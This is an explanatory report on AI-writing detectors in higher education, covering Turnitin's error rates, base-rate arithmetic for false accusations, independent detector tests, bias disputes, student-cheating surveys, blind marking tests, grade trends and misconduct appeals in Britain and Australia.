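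Turnitin's detector mattered more to universities because they already sent student work through the company's software. In February Turnitin announced that the detector had identified 97% of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing in its laboratory, with fewer than one false positive per hundred. It switched the feature on for most customers on 4 April. According to Turnitin's press release, the feature reached 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators, with more than 62 million students. Only staff could see the result. According to the University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*, the company told staff not to use the percentage as the sole basis for action and to take its predictions "with a big grain of salt".

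Within seven weeks Turnitin had to qualify its claims. The detector was giving different results on real essays than in the laboratory, so the company tested it on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT. It found more false positives where the detector reported less than 20% AI writing, and began marking those scores with an asterisk. Turnitin now claimed a false positive rate below 1% only for documents scoring above 20%. It also raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how the detector treated opening and closing sentences, which it had wrongly flagged too often.

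Turnitin also gave a false positive rate of about 4% for single sentences. Chechitelli explains in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* that this is the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a human. Turnitin's false positive rate for documents is instead the share of human-written documents that are flagged. A student whose essay has been flagged needs to know the chance that a flagged essay was written by a human, which cannot be calculated from the document rate alone.

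### How many flagged essays are innocent

To find that share, a university also needs the base rate, the share of all submissions that really were written by AI. Call the base rate p, the share of AI-written essays that the detector flags S, and the false positive rate F. Of all essays, a fraction p is AI-written, and the detector flags a fraction S of those, which makes pS correct flags. The remaining 1 − p are human-written, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction F of those, which makes (1 − p)F wrong flags. Dividing the wrong flags by all the flags gives:

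share of flagged essays that are innocent = (1 − p)F / (pS + (1 − p)F)

If 10% of 10,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 800 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones. That means 90 of its 890 flags, about one in ten, would be wrong. If only 2% of the essays were AI-written, it would flag 160 of the 200 AI-written essays and 98 of the 9,800 human-written ones, so 98 of its 258 flags would be wrong. The table lists these results alongside OpenAI's published rates.

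| Base rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 38% |
| 10% | 26% | 9% | 260 | 810 | 76% |

OpenAI measured its classifier's error rates on deliberately difficult texts, so the classifier might have done better on ordinary essays. At those rates, however, about three of every four flags would have been wrong, even if one student in ten had cheated.

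Turnitin has said that it flags text only when it is "98% sure", but no detector can guarantee the same certainty in every classroom, because the share of flags that are correct depends on the share of submissions written by AI. If Turnitin's detector caught 85% of AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, 98% of its flags would be correct only where AI had written about 37% of the submissions.

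Turnitin's own counts give a rough upper limit on the share of its AI flags that were wrong. By mid-May it had checked 38.5 million submissions, and 9.6% of them scored above 20%. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reported that by July the company had checked 65 million papers and the share was 10.3%. If fewer than 1% of human-written documents scored above 20%, at most about one in ten of these flags was wrong. This limit is an average over many institutions. In a class where few students used AI, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, and the lecturer could not tell this from the report.

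If 2% of essays are AI-written, a flagged essay still has a 62% chance of being one of them. A panel that decided on the balance of probabilities, with the flag as its only evidence, could find all 258 flagged students guilty, including 98 who were innocent. Invented references make AI use more likely before anyone runs the detector, and a set of convincing drafts makes it less likely.

Even a low false positive rate also adds up over a degree. If a student submits 40 honest essays and each has a 1% chance of a wrong flag, the student has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%).

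That figure assumes that the errors are independent, so that a flag on one essay doesn't change the chance of a flag on the next. They may well not be, because a student usually keeps the same style from essay to essay. In an extreme case, a detector with a 1% false positive rate might flag everything that one student in a hundred writes and nothing by the other 99. Most students would then be safer than the calculation suggests, but a few would face repeated accusations, each of which might seem to confirm the ones before.

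### Fourteen tools tested on 54 documents

The companies had measured these error rates themselves. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, ran an independent test between March and May 2023 on 12 publicly available tools and two commercial ones, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck. Nine researchers prepared six documents each:

- one that they wrote themselves in English
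- one that they wrote in another language and put through DeepL or Google Translate
- two that ChatGPT wrote
- one by ChatGPT that they then edited by hand
- one by ChatGPT that they ran through the paraphrasing tool Quillbot

The researchers kept their own texts off the internet so that they could not be in any language model's training data. They ran 54 documents through 14 tools, which produced 756 results. They counted a result as fully correct only if the tool gave a confident and accurate answer. On that measure, Turnitin scored highest at 76%, followed by Compilatio at 74%, and the lowest score was 33%. Average scores varied far more between kinds of document than between tools.

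| Document | Fully correct results | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written in English | 94% | 2% wrongly flagged |
| Human-written, machine-translated | 69% | 11% wrongly flagged |
| ChatGPT, unaltered | 66% | 21% missed |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 30% | 52% missed |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by software | 15% | 71% missed |

Most tools tended to classify text as human-written. Content at Scale classified every document that way, including all the AI-written ones, which made it useless. GPTZero missed only 8% of the AI-written documents but wrongly flagged half of the human-written and translated ones. Turnitin, the best tool, wrongly flagged none and caught every unaltered ChatGPT text, but it missed 10 of the 18 that the researchers had disguised with a few minutes of editing.

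The researchers concluded that the tools were neither accurate nor reliable and that universities should not use them. The results on disguised text strongly support this. There is much less evidence on false accusations, because each tool was tested on only 18 human-written documents, half of them translated. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of human writing would still classify all 18 correctly about 15% of the time, so Turnitin's lack of errors does not confirm its claimed false-positive rate of less than 1%. Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck also knew that the documents were part of a test. It is debatable whether flagging a translated essay is an error, since a person supplied the ideas but software chose the English words.

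### The dispute over non-native writers

A detector with a 1% false positive rate across all students could still have a much higher rate for some of them. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors in March 2023 on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so no student could have used ChatGPT. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

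All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If they had made their mistakes independently, at an average rate of 61%, all seven would have flagged the same essay in at most about three cases. A lecturer who checks a flagged essay with a second detector may therefore get the same mistake again and take it as confirmation.

Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, which are easier to predict, and the 18 essays did have lower perplexity than the rest. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the false positive rate fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. These experiments show that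 word choice affects the score, but ChatGPT had partly written the revised essays, so flagging them was no longer clearly wrong. The results also suggest that detectors may perversely flag a student who writes unaided and miss one who polishes an essay with AI.

The study had limits, several of which its authors listed. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven tested. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, told The Markup that the company's detector should not have the bias because its training data included writing by multilingual students and English speakers from abroad. The two groups of writers, Chinese test candidates and American 13-year-olds, also differed in age, topic and purpose for writing as well as in first language. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026)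 argues that such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of language.

Several later results show little or no bias. Yang Jiang, a research scientist at the American testing organisation ETS, reports that detectors ETS built for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, identified ChatGPT essays with close to 100% accuracy. That leaves little room for a large bias against any sizeable group, but detecting AI writing across every university subject is harder than detecting it in one exam. Pangram, which sells a rival detector, puts Turnitin's false positive rate on texts over 300 words at 1.4% for non-native writers of English and 1.3% for native ones. Both rates are slightly higher than Turnitin claimed, but they differ by only 0.1 percentage points. GPTZero says that version 5.0 of its detector flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays. Those essays are no longer a good test, because they have been public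 since 2023 and a company could have tuned its detector to them.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector. Plagramme, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 2% of essays by non-native writers and 1% by native schoolchildren. Perplexity was higher for the non-native group. Although a limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, grammatical mistakes make it less so, and they had the larger effect in Czech, where words take many different endings. When the researchers gave Plagramme the English essays from Liang's study, it still flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The gap was much smaller than in 2023. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with perplexity, so Liang's explanation does not account for the remaining gap.

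To avoid comparing different writers, Park and colleagues ran manuscripts by non-native authors, and versions of them corrected by native-speaking editors, through 13 openly available detectors. If the detectors simply penalised non-native English, editing should have lowered the scores. Among texts from before ChatGPT, the share wrongly flagged fell after editing from 17% to 8% with one detector but rose from 25% to 32% with another. Liang's study showed a large bias in the free detectors of early 2023, but a university cannot assume that its own detector has the same bias, or none, without testing it on its own students' writing.

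### The first universities to refuse

Turnitin released its detector before universities could run such tests. It offered them no trial, and it said in its launch sheet that customers could not hide the score because adding that option would have delayed the release. Some universities secured an exception. The director of Colorado State University's academic integrity programme describes in *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* how staff recommended a pause in the weeks before the launch. The university joined other members of Unizin, a consortium of American universities, in asking Turnitin to put them on a "suppression list".

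The university gave three reasons. Turnitin had not explained how it reached its scores, and staff and students could not check a flagged passage against a source, as they could with a similarity report. Every essay would receive a score whether or not the instructor wanted one. The university also needed more time to prepare staff for a tool that could affect misconduct investigations. None of these objections depended on a particular error rate, so a more accurate detector would not have resolved them. Colorado State asked a group led by teaching staff to review the tool and recommend whether to adopt it.

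Vanderbilt University in Tennessee gave its staff access to Turnitin's AI detector at launch, but its notice that day, *Turnitin's New AI Writing Detection (and what it means for your teaching)*, warned them that the university had no insight into how the tool worked. Vanderbilt switched it off on 16 August after several months of testing it, meeting Turnitin and talking to other universities. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the university complained that Turnitin had given less than 24 hours' notice of the launch and would say only that its program looked for patterns common in AI writing. Vanderbilt also ruled out other companies' detectors, partly because lecturers would be giving student work to firms whose privacy policies the university did not know.

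Vanderbilt's best-known argument against Turnitin's detector was that, at a false positive rate of 1%, it could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. The estimate is reasonable because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so almost all the papers were human-written. However, Turnitin claimed a rate below 1%, so the true number might have been lower. The university also cited bias against non-native English writers, but the evidence available then came from tests of other detectors.

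Few institutions followed at once. In July 2023 Turnitin said that almost 98% of its customers had enabled the detector, but the company had switched it on for them, so the figure gives little indication of how many had chosen it. The free preview ended that December, and universities then had to license a particular Turnitin product to keep the full feature. Baylor University in Texas let it lapse because of "too much uncertainty", much of it about accuracy, according to its *Turnitin AI Expiration*. Others, including the University of Waterloo in Canada, paid for the detector and later turned it off. Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cited the cost as well as the errors.

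## Measuring AI use and unnoticed AI work, 2024 to 2026

Universities that used a detector in 2023 had no good figure for the base rate, the share of submissions that AI had written. Later surveys and experiments measured related quantities that people often confuse. The share of students who use AI at all includes anyone who asks a chatbot to explain a lecture. The share who use it against the rules is smaller, and depends on what the rules say and whether students understand them. The amount of AI-written work that goes unnoticed depends on the markers as well as the students. Counts of misconduct cases are a poor measure of any of these because they also rise when staff look harder.

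### How many students cheat with AI

The largest study of undergraduates' AI use appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, René Kizilcec of Cornell University and a colleague analysed answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in the United States. According to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for Berkeley's news service, about two-thirds of the students had used generative AI and almost 40% used it at least once a month. Kapoor reports that at least 9% of those who had used AI had cheated with it, which would be about 6% of the whole sample, but Cornell's announcement gives the 9% as a share of all students. The cheating rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov does not know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

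Students may not admit to cheating even in an anonymous survey, so the researchers asked indirectly, using a method called list randomisation. It works as follows:

1. The researchers divide the students at random into two groups.
2. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have lived abroad". Each student reports how many are true, but not which ones.
3. The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth, such as "I have submitted AI-generated content as my own work, knowing it might not be allowed".
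4. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second's. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.09, the fifth statement accounts for the extra 0.09, so about 9% of students have cheated in this way.

A student who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three statements are true. The estimate is sound only if students count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four.

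This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose each harmless statement is true of half the students, independently of the others. With 500 students in each group, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 9% would be indistinguishable from zero. With 47,500 in each group, it would be about 1.3 points. The *Science* survey was therefore large enough to give a useful overall figure, but an estimate for a single subject with 2,000 respondents would have a margin of about 9 points.

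Asking about cheating indirectly can produce a much higher estimate. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) questioned Vietnamese undergraduates both directly and through a list experiment. When asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated with ChatGPT. The list experiment gave an estimate of 23.7%, about two and a half times as high.

Chirikov still calls the *Science* estimate conservative. A list that protects students who know they cheated cannot count those who did not realise that their use of AI broke a rule. He also says the survey already feels as if it came "from a past life", because students answered it in spring 2024.

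Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University make this objection in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026). Chatbots became much better at handling images and audio in May 2024, partway through the survey. That September, after the survey had ended, new reasoning models began to solve problems that lecturers had thought AI could not solve. Chan and Brownell consider the results obsolete for guiding current policy. The 9% is still useful as an early baseline, but a university cannot use it to work out how many of its students cheat in 2026.

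They also doubt the comparison between subjects. Only 5% of biology students reported cheating with AI, but the question covered AI-generated content that students had submitted as their own. A student who asked a chatbot for the answers to a multiple-choice quiz would probably not count that, and large biology courses rely heavily on multiple-choice questions. The low figure may reflect how biology departments assess students more than how honest the students are.

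### Britain's yearly surveys

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has published a survey of undergraduates' AI use every year since 2024. The latest, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), covers 1,054 full-time students polled in December 2025.

| Share of students who had | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used AI for any purpose | 66% | 92% | 95% |
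| used generative AI to prepare assessed work | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| put AI text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |

Freeman (2025), summarising the previous year's survey, gave the last of these figures as 18%, but the 2026 report gives 8% for that year. In 2026 the most common uses of AI for assessed work were explaining concepts (61%), summarising articles (49%) and suggesting research ideas (40%). A quarter of students had included AI-generated text after editing it themselves.

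The 94% is much higher than the 9% in the *Science* survey mainly because the questions differ. HEPI counts any use of generative AI in preparing assessed work, much of which universities allow or require. Students also tend to approve of what they do with AI. In 2026, the share who had used it in a particular way differed from the share who found that use acceptable by an average of four percentage points.

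HEPI's 12% is closer to a measure of cheating, but it does not show whether the assignment allowed AI text. At Level 4 of the AI Assessment Scale, for example, a student can submit a draft written by a chatbot. The 12% also leaves out students who broke a rule but edited the chatbot's text first. The surveys also differ because HEPI asked students directly, in another country and almost two years later, when AI use was far more common.

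Neither survey measures the share of assignments that contain AI text, which a university needs to know to interpret a detector's flags. HEPI asked whether students had "ever" put AI text into assessed work, so a student who did it once counts the same as one who always does it. Suppose 100 students have each submitted 20 assignments, and 12 of them have used AI text. If each of the 12 used it once, 12 of the 2,000 assignments contain it, or 0.6%. If they used it every time, the figure is 12%. With the detector described earlier, which catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about two-thirds of flags would be wrong in the first case and about one in twelve in the second.

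### The University of Reading's blind test

Surveys also cannot show how much AI-written work gets past markers. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested this by submitting AI-written exam answers for a psychology degree at the University of Reading in England. Senior staff approved the test, but the markers did not know about it.

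In summer 2023 the university's IT staff created accounts for 33 invented students. The researchers used these accounts to submit 63 scripts to online exams in five modules, alongside 1,134 from real students. Students took the exams at home and were allowed to use books and the internet, but not AI. In three modules, they had two and a half hours to write four short answers of up to 200 words each. In the other two, they had eight hours to write a 1,500-word essay.

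The researchers gave each question to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, with a standard instruction that set the length and asked for references to academic literature. They deleted reference lists and lightly formatted the essays, but made no other changes. When two invented students had to answer the same question, the researchers pressed "regenerate" for another version, and they did not discard weak answers.

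Lecturers and trained PhD students marked the scripts anonymously, as usual. A second member of staff then reviewed a random sample, along with every script that had failed or raised suspicion. The marking software had no AI detector, but the department had told markers to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true", material from outside the course, and references that did not support the claims. Nearly all the markers knew that AI threatened exams, and ChatGPT was in the news daily.

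Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two cases. All four were sets of short answers, and none of the 17 essays raised suspicion. The unflagged AI scripts also scored well:

- On average, their grades were just over half a degree classification above the students', or a little over five marks out of 100.
- Only 16% of student scripts beat the median AI grade in their module.
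- In four modules, the AI scripts almost always had a higher median grade than a random sample of the same number of student scripts.
- In the final-year module they did so only 19% of the time.

The final-year result rests on three scripts, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 struggled with more advanced work. Students are less confident that AI would do well. In HEPI's 2026 survey, about 42% agreed that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 25% of arts and humanities students did.

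The test probably overstates how well markers would have caught a careful cheat, who could have edited the AI's answers. But a lecturer who has watched a dissertation develop over months has more evidence to judge by than someone marking an anonymous exam. Some real students may also have used AI, so the grades do not reliably compare GPT-4 with unaided students. The test also did not measure how often markers wrongly suspected real students, so it cannot show whether greater vigilance would have done more good than harm.

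### Newer tests, and markers trained to spot AI

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the Reading grades are historical. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) describes a later test in mathematical reasoning, where graders unknowingly marked lightly edited AI solutions. Only one grader had been suspicious. The others said they could not distinguish the AI solutions from students' work even after learning which was which. They reported that AI answers often contained misleading claims, which are hard to assess in a complex argument. A false step justifies deducting marks, but it does not show who wrote the proof, since students make false steps too.

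The Open University tested in Britain whether training could help markers spot AI work better, with funding from NCFE, an awarding body and education charity. Mellor reports in *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* that 43 markers graded almost 1,000 scripts and flagged any they thought AI had written. According to the Association of Colleges' *Student report*, each marker received 16 answers, ten by students and six by AI. The scripts covered 17 types of assessment. AI did particularly well at level 3, roughly the standard of A-levels, and less well at higher levels.

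NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* reports that markers caught more of the AI scripts after a short training programme, except at level 3. They also wrongly flagged many more students. The Open University found that training made markers more confident and better able to explain a "gut feeling", but they began to see signs of AI everywhere. Looking for AI use also added substantially to their workload.

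The training had this effect because some typical signs of AI writing, such as superficial answers that drift from the question, are also typical of weaker students, who were therefore at particular risk of a false accusation. The danger may be greater in ordinary marking if AI writes a smaller share of the scripts than in the study, where it wrote more than a third of each marker's scripts. If AI had written 10 of 100 essays and a trained marker wrongly flagged 10% of the other 90, nine honest students would face suspicion, along with at most ten who had used AI.

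The researchers recommended spending less effort on detection and more on writing better questions. Four types of task held up best: planning an activity, writing for a particular audience, reporting an observation and reflecting on one's own work. These results come from the models available at the time, so a university would need to test such tasks on current models before relying on them.

*Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) draws on discussions with nearly 100 students and more than 200 staff at British institutions. Many of the students were frustrated that their universities did not seem able to tell human work from AI work.

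### Coursework marks and exam marks

If students hand in AI work that markers don't notice, their coursework marks should rise without a matching rise in their supervised exam marks. Some courses show a very large gap. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes an economics course at Brown University in the United States, where Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a take-home midterm exam. The average was 96%, compared with 65% to 80% in the past, and many students used the same roundabout proof that ChatGPT produced. Serrano then moved the final exam into a supervised room. Eighteen students dropped the course, nine missed the exam, and the average fell to 48.6%, the lowest in the course's history.

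A comparison with earlier midterms suggests that AI added between 16 and 31 points, if the exam was about as difficult as before. The 47-point drop from the midterm to the final is a poor measure of how much AI helped, because the two exams had different questions and a final may be harder than a midterm.

*Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) reports a similar gap in a Python programming course with 41 students in spring 2025. About 90% of the students scored at least 90% on short take-home tests, but only 5% did so in supervised exams. The course allowed AI in take-home work, so these students were not cheating, but their take-home scores were a poor measure of what they could do alone. However, short homework tests are often easier than exams, and without results from before ChatGPT it is impossible to say how much of the gap is new.

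### What has happened to grades since 2022

Larger studies compare how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in courses where AI was easier to use and courses where it was harder to use. For example, if the share of A grades rises from 40% to 48% in essay-based courses and from 40% to 43% in exam-based courses, researchers treat the three-point rise in the exam-based courses as general drift. That leaves five percentage points that AI might explain. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that grades in both kinds of course would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT.

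Economists and education researchers have applied it at universities in Israel, Texas and Michigan. The studies are *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd), *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), and *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

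| Study | Data | What made a course open to AI | Change in grades linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues | About 36,000 students in Israel | Most of the grade came from take-home work | Up 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 |
| Chirikov | 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses in Texas | More of the tasks involved writing or coding | A grades up 13 percentage points; average up 0.12 on a 4-point scale |
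| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | 138,386 students in Michigan | More of the grade came from unsupervised work | Average up 0.01 to 0.07 on a 4-point scale |

The 13-point rise in Texas is for a course with only writing and coding tasks, compared with a course with none. Such tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies a rise of about three points. The actual share of A grades across the courses rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

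Chirikov also tested whether grades rose because AI helped students learn more. If so, grades should have risen in courses that relied on exams as well as those that relied on homework. Writing and coding tasks had almost no effect on the share of A grades in courses where homework counted for little, but the effect was 16 percentage points larger where homework counted for more. Courses with more oral presentations, which AI cannot deliver for a student, saw no such rise. This suggests that AI was doing students' work for them, although it doesn't show whether this was cheating or use that the lecturer allowed.

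A study at UMass Amherst also found no sign that AI improved exam results. One section of an economics course encouraged 29 students to use AI with guidance, while another barred 28 students from using it. Exam scores and final grades did not measurably differ, but with so few students, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

The Michigan results are less clear because of the pandemic. Between 2020 and 2022, courses moved online and changed their assessments, instructors probably graded more leniently, and courses did not all return to normal at the same time. Grades in the courses most open to AI rose by 0.01 points more than in the least open ones when compared with the years before the pandemic, which could easily be chance. The difference is 0.07 points when the pandemic years are the baseline, which is statistically significant but still small. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues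 see no good reason to prefer either comparison and conclude that there is no robust effect. They can rule out an average rise above 0.11 points, less than half the step from a B− to a B.

They also question the Israeli result. Hausman and colleagues let a course move between the "open" and "closed" groups when its assessment changed, and their estimates are no longer statistically significant in the strictest versions that keep only courses whose status stayed the same. Michigan's results differ less from Texas's than the conclusions suggest, because most Michigan estimates are statistically compatible with those from the other two universities. Michigan's syllabus archive also leaves out some of the largest programmes, including business administration and computer science, where AI may have had more effect.

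Average grades could stay flat even if students were not doing their own work. A lecturer who gives an A to the top 30% of the class will award the same number of As however many essays AI writes, and other lecturers may raise their standards. Michigan's syllabuses show little sign of a sudden move to supervised exams after ChatGPT's release. In the typical student's courses, unsupervised work counted for about 60% of the grade in autumn 2022 and between 50% and 63% afterwards.

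Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore checked whether AI had changed which students received high grades. Before the pandemic, each extra 100 points on the SAT, an American university entrance test, was associated with a grade 0.21 points higher among students in the same course. They did not find that this link weakened more in courses open to AI than in other courses. But the link could persist even if AI wrote much of the coursework, because students with high test scores may also be better at directing a chatbot and correcting its mistakes.

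## Accusations, appeals and universities that turned detectors off, 2024 to 2026

The number of students accused of submitting AI-written essays rose quickly after 2023, though universities could not count the AI-written essays that markers missed. Many of the cases began with a detector score. Hearing panels, courts and the OIA, the student complaints body for England and Wales, then had to decide how much weight to give the score as evidence.

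### How many cases universities recorded

Russell Group universities penalised more than 2,000 undergraduates for misusing generative AI in 2024-25, up from about 700 the year before. The universities released these figures under the Freedom of Information Act, and DESIblitz, a British online magazine, reported them. University College London and Imperial College London expelled students that year, and Glasgow and Leeds did so in 2025. The Russell Group said better reporting might explain part of the rise. The total is incomplete because seven of the group's 24 members do not record AI investigations.

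Most British figures are affected by poor records. When asked for its numbers, the University of East Anglia found 453 formal investigations in a single category of misconduct but could not say how many involved AI without reading every file (*FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct*). Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) reported up to a fifteenfold increase in suspected cases at some institutions, but an increase of that size could be a rise from two cases to thirty. Scottish Legal News' *AI cheating cases on the rise among Scots law students* found dozens of confirmed cases in Scottish law degrees. In Australia, Noise@UNSW's *UNSW's rising academic misconduct* reported a 43% rise in UNSW's plagiarism and misconduct cases in 2024, but that figure includes cases that did not involve AI.

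Universities record few cases compared with the number of students who say they submit AI text. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 12% of students said they had put AI text directly into assessed work. At a university with 20,000 undergraduates, that would be 2,400 students, more than the reported number of penalties across the Russell Group in a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the 2,400 would have had permission and others would have done it in an earlier year. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that universities penalise only a small share of students who break the rules.

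Few of these cases reach an outside body. The OIA described a "small but growing number" of AI cases in its 2025 annual report, *Sharing learning from complaints*, and its summary of that year's casework said AI had not been an area of rapid growth. The OIA suspects that students are less likely to complain when the penalty is light or the university treats a first offence as a chance to teach them the rules. A low number of complaints therefore does not show that universities decide most cases correctly.

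### From a detector score to a finding

Australian Catholic University (ACU) told its staff in May 2024 how to build a case. According to Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, a lecturer could treat Turnitin's score as an initial "flag" but needed other evidence before referring the student for investigation. The university suggested looking for:

- invented references or quotations
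- incorrect information
- material that is repetitive, slightly off topic or has the wrong focus
- very short editing times, with no drafts
- an absence of typing errors

These signs differ greatly in strength. As the earlier calculation showed, if AI wrote 2% of essays, an essay flagged by a typical detector has a 62% chance of being AI-written. If the lecturer then finds invented references, and these are ten times as common in AI-written essays as in others, the chance rises to about 94%. If she finds only an absence of typing errors, and this is one and a half times as common in AI-written essays, it rises to about 71%. The 71% figure assumes that the absence of errors is independent of the detector's flag. But clean, regular prose may have helped raise the detector's score, in which case the lecturer would be counting the same evidence twice.

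The usual rules on notice and evidence apply after a referral, and the OIA's *Casework note* on AI adds that the student should see any detector report. It permits universities to use these reports if decision-makers understand the software's limits and weigh its results against other information. A panel should also consider whether its assumptions about AI writing could count against a student who is disabled or speaks English as a second language.

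In July 2025 the OIA published six anonymous case summaries with mixed outcomes, though Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reported them as a series of student victories. In the cases below, the OIA mostly criticised how universities had handled the rest of the evidence.

A postgraduate's essay received a high AI score and cited works that did not exist. The student said they had probably recorded some of their many sources incorrectly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university gave great weight to the false references and failed the student for the module. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) was concerned that the university had not explained why it found the student's evidence unpersuasive, and the university agreed to reconsider. The OIA did not dispute that invented references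 can point to AI. Careless note-taking might produce a reference that mixes up the details of two real articles, but it is a much weaker explanation for a plausible article that the named author never wrote.

After detection software flagged an autistic student's essay, the student described how they had planned it and sent the university notes. The same software had already flagged another of the student's essays, which the university had accepted was not written by AI. The panel compared the new essay with the student's other work but never showed the student some of the pieces it used. In its summary, *AI and academic misconduct*, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) accepted that the panel had looked beyond the detector report, but upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the planning evidence or given sufficient reasons. When the university heard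 the case again, it found no misconduct.

Many universities use a viva, an oral examination about the submitted work, to test whether the student wrote it. An international student whose coursework Turnitin had flagged did badly in one and was given a mark of zero. The student said that a long time had passed since the work was submitted. The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had shared none of its evidence beforehand, had asked about the subject but not about how the student did the assignment, and had relied on the viva alone. A poor performance is only moderate evidence that a student did not write an essay, since students may forget parts of their own work and those who did not write it can study it the night before. Questions about the choices a student made while writing, checked against their notes, are harder to prepare for.

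A student told examiners in a viva that AI had helped with a dissertation, but had not declared this on the form as the university required. The university gave a mark of zero, and the student complained of getting no credit for honesty. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) let the mark stand because the university had considered the notes and written responses as well as the admission, and had previously drawn the student's attention to the rules. In another case, a university said that a student had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the OIA found from the transcript that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. The panel had also not asked for drafts, although its own procedures required this, or considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA nevertheless accepted a separate finding that another person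 had given the student too much help.

### Australian Catholic University's 2024 cases

Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a final-year nursing student who was accused by email during her placement. ACU took six months to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job.

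At Australian Catholic University (ACU), a detector report attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI. The student sent dozens of pages of evidence and asked to see the university's evidence. ACU sent back the report without its highlighting, which left only the original essay. Staff asked other students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The student said that the university had no search warrant, but that students complied because they might otherwise have to repeat a unit.

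Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the ABC's figures "substantially overstated". She said that investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, that they immediately dismissed any case resting only on Turnitin's detector, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. The ABC reported emails and other documents indicating that ACU had regularly relied on the detector report alone. Both accounts could be partly true if staff accused students based on a detector score and investigators dismissed the cases months later. Those students would still have faced an accusation and had their results withheld.

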